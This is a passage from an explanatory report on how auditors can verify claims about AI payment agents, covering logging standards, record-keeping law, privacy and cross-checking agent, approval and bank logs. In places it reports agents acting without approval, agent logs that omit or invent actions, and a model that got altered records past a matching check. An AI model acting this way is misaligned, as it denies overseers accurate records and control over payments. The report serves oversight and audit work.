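Zhao points out that this list omits the arguments that determine an action's effect, such as the recipient of an email. For the supplier's invoice, an entry could meet all seven requirements with "treasury agent, for Ms Keller, payment service, send payment, allowed, Wednesday 11:41, P-4821, normal risk, no withdrawals". That entry doesn't include the payee or the amount, so it would also fit a payment of 1.8 million euros to a criminal. The list also omits the data behind the decision and what the approver saw.

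Another draft on the IETF's site addresses the missing arguments. It defines a signed record, called a permit, that is tied to the exact request the company authorised. A closure record then holds the fingerprint of the request that the agent's software recorded sending. If someone changed the amount between authorisation and sending, the closure record won't match the permit.

The other drafts fill different gaps:

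| Draft | What it adds for a payment record | What a company still has to solve |
|---|---|---|
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Separate types of record for conversations, actions, delegation and changes of authority, linked by one identifier | The formats are only examples, and a service may refuse to record what happened |
| Sharif | Whether the software wrote the entry before or after the action, and which component wrote it | The agent may still write its own record |
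| Emirdag | An exact chain calculation and an outside custodian | The record describes a completed action and has no field for the approver's screen |

None of these is a finished standard, and the three drafts in the table are only individual proposals. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless someone renews them, and Emirdag's was due to expire on 15 October 2026.

The formal standards bodies are not much further along. Zhao reports that ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, reached its final-draft stage in August 2026. In late September, the European standard prEN 18229-1 was still awaiting approval. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI that is already in force, requires event logs but doesn't define their structure, according to another draft submitted to the IETF. A company that buys a logging product now should make sure it can export complete records,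 because it may well have to convert them later.

### Legal duties to keep records

#### The EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically over their lifetime. As adopted in 2024, Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26 puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records they must already keep under financial services law.

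These duties apply later than the Act originally required. Zhao reports that a July 2026 amending regulation set a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Documents written for the original timetable, including Sharif's draft, still give August 2026.

Annex III includes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness, so a bank's loan agent will probably be high-risk, while an agent that pays a company's suppliers probably won't be. If the bank buys the loan agent from a software firm, the firm has to build in the logging, and both have to keep the logs they control.

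The six-month minimum is too short for most audits. If the agent refuses a loan in January and an auditor examines that year's decisions the following February, a log kept only for the minimum period will have been deleted about seven months earlier. National accounting and tax laws usually require companies to keep payment records for several years, which is a more sensible period for the disclosure too.

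Zhao notes that Article 12 of the Act also doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent, or who should write them. A bank could therefore meet the requirement with a log that the agent's own software wrote.

#### US rules for brokers and banks

The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 17a-4 requires US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep order tickets for three years and ledgers for six. Under a 2022 amendment, they can keep electronic records either in storage that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system that can recreate the original after any change and records who made the change and when.

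The second option resembles the correction entries in the treasury record but doesn't require an outside checkpoint, so it offers less protection against a firm that rewrites its own log. The rule was not written for AI agents. A trading agent's order clearly needs a ticket, but it is less clear whether the firm must keep the agent's intermediate reasoning. The rule covers messages about the firm's business, so a firm would be wise to treat a disclosure to a trader as one of them.

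Banks have no agent-specific equivalent. According to Hsu and colleagues, the US banking agencies' April 2026 model-risk guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks' other duties still apply when an agent does the work. Under Regulation B, for example, a lender must keep a consumer's credit application and the information used to evaluate it for 25 months.

### Privacy and confidentiality

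A full record of the supplier's payment contains bank details, the clerk's name, and a log of what Ms Keller opened before she decided. If the agent reads the whole invoice inbox, its saved data may also include unrelated letters. For a loan, the record contains the applicant's income and debts. Shi and DiFranzo note that a full trace can also expose a company's proprietary reasoning. A hash chain seems to make this data impossible to delete, because removing an old entry breaks every link after it.

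The usual solution is to put only each item's fingerprint in the chain and keep the content in ordinary storage with its own access rules. When the company deletes a letter, the fingerprint stays and the chain can still be verified. Sharif's format marks the deleted item's place with a "tombstone". Emirdag's uses a redaction receipt, which records the removed value's fingerprint and the policy under which the company removed it.

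Someone can work out the original from its fingerprint if there are few enough possibilities to try. For example, there are only 100 million possible amounts up to 1 million euros, counted in cents, and a laptop can hash all of them within minutes to find the one that matches. The software should add a long random number, called a salt, to the content before hashing, and store the two together. Once the company has deleted both the salt and the content, nobody can recover the amount by guessing.

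Deleting a record limits what the auditor can verify. If someone later produces a copy of the letter, she can use the salt to check it against the fingerprint, but only if somebody kept the salt. Without both the copy and the salt, she can establish only that something was there. The company should therefore decide how long to keep each item. It might keep the approvers' screens and the data snapshot for as long as the payment record, and delete unrelated letters from the inbox after a few weeks. Once a payment is in dispute, the company should stop deleting any of its records.

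The right to erasure under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has exceptions for data that a bank is legally required to keep and for data it needs for legal claims. A rejected loan applicant therefore can't have the record of the rejection erased while the law requires the bank to keep it. The exceptions don't cover data the bank never needed.

Some data should never enter the log. AIMS recommends recording an identifier or fingerprint of an access token instead of the full token, because a thief who found a valid token in the log might be able to make payments with it.

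Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that each registration in a transparency log shows outside parties that something happened at that moment, even if the log receives only fingerprints. A burst of entries from a company's treasury at midnight might hint at a takeover. Sending one Merkle root each evening hides the number and timing of individual payments, but the day's entries can be changed until the root is sent. A company can accept that risk for small payments and register large ones individually.

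Kühlewind and Birkholz also suggest encrypting sensitive content so that only a named auditor can read it. They suggest using a different identifier with each outside service, so that the services can't combine their records into a profile of the user. The company then has to keep a private list linking those identifiers so that its own auditor can connect the records.

If its money doesn't arrive, the supplier needs only the identifier P-4821, the time of the transfer, the last digits of the receiving account, and the name of someone who can look up the rest of the record.

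## Testing claims against the record

An auditor often starts from a claim the company makes about itself, such as "a person approves every large payment". Even a complete record of the 180,000-euro payment can't prove this, because the claim covers every large payment. The claim also doesn't define "large" or "approves", or specify a period.

Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable if four things are fixed before the check begins: the policy and its version, the actions and the period, the records with a named writer for each, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies no policy. The method comes from assurance work, where an accountant checks before accepting a job whether there are suitable criteria to test against and enough evidence to reach a conclusion.

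For the treasury agent, the auditor and the company might agree on this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy and version | Two-approver rule, version 7: before release, two different people with sufficient limits approve the payee, account and amount |
| Actions and period | Every payment above 100,000 euros that the agent sent between 1 January and 31 December |
| Records and writers | Agent log (the agent's software); approval log (the authorisation server, which another team runs); bank log (the bank) |
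| Decision rule | One payment that broke the rule contradicts the claim; support requires evidence that the records cover every payment and that each one followed the rule |

The new claim is narrower than the original statement. It leaves out payments of 90,000 euros and any that employees send without the agent, so a company that advertises the original statement should publish the new claim beside it. If version 7 took effect only in April, the payments from January to March need a separate claim. Agreeing on the rule first also prevents the company from deciding, after it finds a late approval, that "approves" includes approving the next day.

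### Three possible verdicts

The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one payment in scope broke the policy. If the violation is a missing approval, the approval log must be complete for the relevant period, because an incomplete log may have lost the approval. The claim is supported only if the records cover every payment in scope and show that each one followed the policy. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor names the record that would have settled it.

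Zhao's worked case is a hypothetical written for teaching, and it concerns emails rather than payments. In its first stage, the auditor has only the agent's settings, which include an approval step. The auditor can't tell from these whether the claim is true, because settings show only what an agent could do. Similarly, a screenshot of a company's two-approver setting doesn't show that two people approved a particular payment.

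### Matching the agent, approval and bank logs

Suppose the bank's log lists 400 transfers above 100,000 euros from the account the agent uses. For 397 of them, including P-4821, the three logs agree. The table shows P-4821 and the other three, with invented details:

| Payment | Agent log | Approval log | Bank log | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-4821, 180,000 euros | Sent at 11:41 | Approvals at 11:00 and 11:40 for this account and amount | Same account and amount, 11:41 | Conforms |
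| P-5107, 140,000 euros | Sent at 16:20 | Approvals at 16:05 and 17:10 | Same account and amount, 16:20 | Violation |
| P-5330, 125,000 euros | Sent at 09:30, "both approvers agreed" | Log for that day lost in a move to new storage | Same account and amount, 09:30 | Undecidable |
| No identifier, 110,000 euros | No entry | No entry | Transfer at 22:14 | Undecidable until somebody establishes who sent it |

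P-5107 contradicts the claim for the whole year, even if the other 399 payments were perfect. The second approver agreed 50 minutes after the money had left, too late to stop it. The payment may have been legitimate, but the auditor should ask why the payment system released an order with only one approval, because it could release a payment for a forged invoice in the same way.

Rupawalla treats late consent the same way. In one simulated task, an agent had to divide $10,105.91 between a customer's operating account and credit line without knowing how much the customer needed for payroll. One agent put everything into the operating account without asking. The simulated bank manager later told it to leave the money there, but the attempt still failed. An agent would also fail if it guessed the right amount before anyone had confirmed it.

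The agent's note that both approvers agreed to payment P-5330 is an unverified claim. The approvals don't appear in the surviving records but may have been recorded at the time, so the auditor can't call the payment a violation. The lost log is a separate finding about the company's record-keeping.

The fourth transfer appears only in the bank's log. If the order came through a login that only the agent uses, and the approval log is complete, the transfer is a second violation. If employees share the login, the auditor can't tell whether the agent sent the order.

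#### Why both directions matter

Tracing payments from the agent's log to the bank's log tests occurrence, which means that the recorded payments happened. Tracing them in the other direction tests completeness, which means that every payment that happened is in the record. *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of US listed companies, includes both among the assertions that a company makes in its financial statements. An auditor who started from the agent's log would have checked 399 payments and missed the transfer at 22:14.

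The best evidence for two-way matching comes from Dai and colleagues, who tested programming agents and kept a second log outside the agent's software. Software that compared the two logs using rules fixed in advance caught 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered ones. In an earlier set of runs, panels of three people who read the agent's record without the second log recognised 37% of altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of genuine ones.

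In these tests, a model with access to the matching rules got false entries accepted by repeating a genuine sentence, which then matched the same outside entry twice. Letting each outside entry match only once, along with a small repair, stopped this. Similarly, two ledger entries of 6,000 euros could both match a single bank transfer, so treasury software should use each transfer only once.

The auditor should list the harmless reasons why records might differ before seeing the mismatches, because it is easy to invent an innocent explanation for each one afterwards. Bank logs, for example, can differ from company logs because the bank deducts a fee or combines several payments into one. On one set of 115 unaltered records, the software flagged 37 when it used only the exemptions that the researchers had named beforehand, and one after they added more.

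Even three matching logs don't show that the company received what it paid for. Gong therefore includes a service-delivery receipt in the evidence that should accompany an agent's payment.

### Three conditions for support

Zhao proves that an auditor can find a claim supported only if the evidence meets three conditions. The proofs compare two possible histories that leave the same records.

An auditor needs an independent record to test the claim that all of an agent's payments were approved. Suppose the agent's log lists 399 payments, all properly approved. The agent may have made exactly those payments, or it may have made one more without approval and left it out. The log is identical in both cases, so any rule that uses only the log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the verdict must be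 "undecidable". The bank's log distinguishes the two cases because it lists 399 transfers in the first and 400 in the second.

*Approval bound to the action's terms.* If the approval log records only that Ms Keller approved "a payment" at 11:00, the entry would look the same if she had approved a payment to a different account. In five of Rupawalla's attempts, an agent had approval to post a loan payment of $33,973.81 and posted $33,953.34 instead. The lower amount was the correct payoff, but nobody had approved it. An approval log without amounts would have shown all five payments as approved.

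An auditor needs to test a log's completeness separately from its integrity. Suppose the agent's log is signed and hash-chained, and an outside party holds a checkpoint. If the agent makes an extra payment and never logs it, the signatures, hash chain and checkpoint all still verify, just as they would if it had never made the payment. An auditor who asks whether the log contains every payment therefore can't accept "our logs are tamper-proof" as an answer.

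Contradicting a claim takes much less evidence than supporting it. For example, one confirmed payment missing from a complete approval log is enough to contradict the claim that every payment was approved, while supporting that claim requires records that would have revealed any unapproved payment. Similarly, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* notes that auditors generally need less evidence to conclude that a control doesn't work than to conclude that it does.

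#### Limits of the proofs

The proofs depend on a simplified model in which independent writers accurately record whatever passes through them and the company can't alter their records. In this model, an approval from Ms Keller's account always comes from Ms Keller, and the agent may omit actions but never invents them.

Each assumption can fail in a treasury department. Someone may have borrowed Ms Keller's phone. Agents do invent actions, so the auditor should require a matching bank entry before accepting that a payment in the agent's log took place.

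The bank's log may also reach the auditor as a spreadsheet from the company, which could have deleted a line. The PCAOB requires US auditors to find out how the company received and processed such electronic information, and to test either whether the company changed it or the controls over it. The rule applies to fiscal years that begin on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). Getting the log straight from the bank avoids most of this work.

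The three conditions are necessary but not sufficient. An agent that can pay from accounts at two banks could meet all three conditions at one bank and still make unapproved payments from the other. Zhao hasn't tested the method on real or simulated agents. To test it, researchers would plant known violations, delete some of the records, and count how often auditors reached the right verdict, including "undecidable".

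### Running a check again

The logs show that a check passed, but the auditor may also want to know whether it should have passed. The auditor can test this by repeating the check, a method called reperformance. The PCAOB ranks reperformance as the strongest of four kinds of test, above inspecting documents, watching people work and asking them questions. Asking questions is never enough on its own to conclude that a control works.

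For P-4821, the auditor runs version 4 of the call-back rule on the data snapshot from Tuesday at 14:05. The snapshot contains a bank account that changed six days earlier and no call to the supplier since, so the rule should return "fail", matching the recorded result. If it returns "pass", the saved data, the rule or the software differs from what the company used on Tuesday.

The auditor has to use the saved inputs. Today's data include Wednesday's call, so the check would pass, which says nothing about Tuesday.

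This works for fixed rules, but if a model judged whether the invoice looked genuine, the auditor should run that version of the model many times and compare the recorded answer with the range of results. The auditor can do this only while that version is available.

The PCAOB allows a benchmarking strategy for automated controls, in which the auditor relies on an earlier test after establishing that the program hasn't changed. This can save work in later years on fixed rules in ordinary software, such as a two-approver rule. It is a poor fit for a check that runs on a language model, because the developer may update the model several times a year.

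A successful rerun still doesn't show that the inputs were true. If the clerk logged a call that he never made, the call-back check will pass every time. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) separates a record's form from its truth and shows how little a check of the form can establish. Brandes made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records, each version with one defect. A format checker rejected every version that lacked a required field and accepted all the others. It also accepted a record whose claim, rule, scope and limits were blank.

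### What a sample of 59 payments shows

If the logs share an identifier, software can match all 400 payments in seconds. Other tests, such as reading the invoice or confirming with a supplier that the call took place, need a person. The auditor may run these on a random sample.

Suppose she tests 59 payments and finds no exceptions. If 5% of all payments were exceptions, the chance of such a clean sample would be

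0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 4.8%.

She can therefore state with 95% confidence that the exception rate is below about 5%. PCAOB's *AS 2315* gives nearly the same example, in which finding no exceptions among 60 items can justify relying on a control when the auditor tolerates a 5% rate. With two or more exceptions, the auditor may conclude that the risk of a rate above 5% is too great. If she had found one exception, she would have needed a sample of 93 to support the same 5% limit.

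This doesn't show that the claim holds for every payment. With 59 clean results, the 95% confidence limit still allows for as many as 18 exceptions among the 400 payments. If there is only one exception, the sample has an 85% chance of missing it, because 341 of the 400 payments are outside the sample. To have a 95% chance of catching it, she would have to test 380.

A 5% limit makes sense for judging whether the accounts are reliable, because most exceptions don't make the accounts wrong. It is much too loose for fraud, since a single exception could cost the company 180,000 euros. The auditor should therefore examine every payment to a recently changed account and sample only the rest. She can't project the results for the payments to changed accounts onto the others, because she chose them for being risky.

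Sampling standards and Zhao's verdicts treat missing records differently. If P-5330 is in the sample and the auditor has no other way to test it, PCAOB standards ordinarily require her to count it as an exception. Under Zhao's rule, P-5330 is undecidable. Both treatments are reasonable because they answer different questions. An auditor deciding how far to rely on a control should not give the company the benefit of the doubt for a lost log. She also shouldn't accuse Ms Keller of skipping an approval, because the PCAOB notes that a payment without evidence of approval may have been properly authorised.

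Larger samples don't help if the test is poor. An auditor who compares approvers' names but not account numbers will miss a redirected payment even if she examines every one.

### What the whole population adds

Auditors can test every item when software can do the work, and the PCAOB's 2024 amendments, printed in the Federal Register (2024), cover how they should investigate the items that such tests flag. With data on all 400 payments, the auditor can also look for patterns that no single payment reveals. These results are invented:

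| Measure | Result for the year | Question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | Managers waived the call-back for 6 of 400 payments | Why did one manager grant five of the six? |
| Time per approval | Median of four minutes, but 70 of about 800 approvals took under five seconds | Had these approvers read the invoice elsewhere? |
| Data age at execution | The cash balance was more than six hours old for 12 payments | Why did the payment system release them? |
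| Confidence against outcomes | The agent was 97% confident in 300 payments, and 20 needed correction instead of the expected 9 | Which types of payment account for the excess? |

A sample of 59 would contain about one of the six waivers, so the auditor would probably not see that most came from the same manager.

Each measure can be misleading. An override rate near zero may mean that exceptions are rare or that employees have found a way around the rule. A short approval time is stronger evidence that the approver skipped the checks than a long one is that they did them. Nobody can compare two account numbers and open a phone log in three seconds, but a screen may stay open for 40 minutes while the approver is away. Approval fatigue should make approval times shorter towards the end of a long queue.

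Outcomes are the hardest to measure. A supplier may take two months to report that it was never paid, so the auditor should leave recent payments out of the comparison or mark their outcomes as unknown. Payments that approvers refused have no outcome, and the agent was probably wrong most often about these, so its confidence will look more accurate than it is.

People also adapt to what the company measures. If managers receive a monthly list of approvals made in under five seconds, approvers will learn to wait six seconds. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who responded to record-keeping meant for accountability by changing the timing or content of records, or by falsifying them.

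### Audits of internal control over financial reporting

Many US listed companies already pay an auditor to test controls like these every year. Internal control over financial reporting covers the procedures that make a company's accounts reliable, including those that prevent or promptly detect unauthorised payments large enough to matter in the accounts. The auditor tests whether a control would work if people followed it, and whether they followed it and had the authority and competence to do so. If an agent prepares payments or ledger entries, the auditor has to understand it too.

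These audits test something different from what Zhao asked. P-5107 contradicts the claim about "every payment", but the PCAOB accepts that a control can be effective without working perfectly every time. A clean audit opinion therefore does not show that a person approved every large payment.

Conversely, all 400 payments might have had two approvals on time even though the agent's login had permission to release payments without any. Under the PCAOB's standard, the severity of such a weakness depends on what could reasonably go wrong and how large the error could be, not on whether anything did go wrong. If the resulting misstatement could be material, this may be a material weakness, and a single material weakness means the company's controls are not effective.

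Well-designed controls also have limits that testing cannot remove. AICPA's *An Audit of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2019), a standard from the American accountants' institute, lists lapses in judgement, collusion and managers who override the controls. If Ms Keller and Mr Novak agree to pay a false invoice from a friend, the approval log will show that two people approved it on time and within their approval limits.

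### What no record shows

The approval software recorded that Ms Keller had the disclosure open for eight minutes and looked at the phone log entry. It couldn't record whether she understood why the number on file since 2023 was safer to call than the one on the invoice. An auditor can ask her, but her answer a year later is weak evidence. The company learns more by giving her a planted test payment in which the call-back went to the wrong number, although that shows only what she notices that day.

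Some events leave no trace in any system. A manager may tell Mr Novak in the corridor to stop asking questions about a supplier. The clerk may take a call from the criminal on his own phone before he makes the official call. More independent records mean fewer of these gaps, but the auditor can't count the ones that remain. She can report that she found no unapproved payment in the bank's log, and name the accounts and dates that the log covers.
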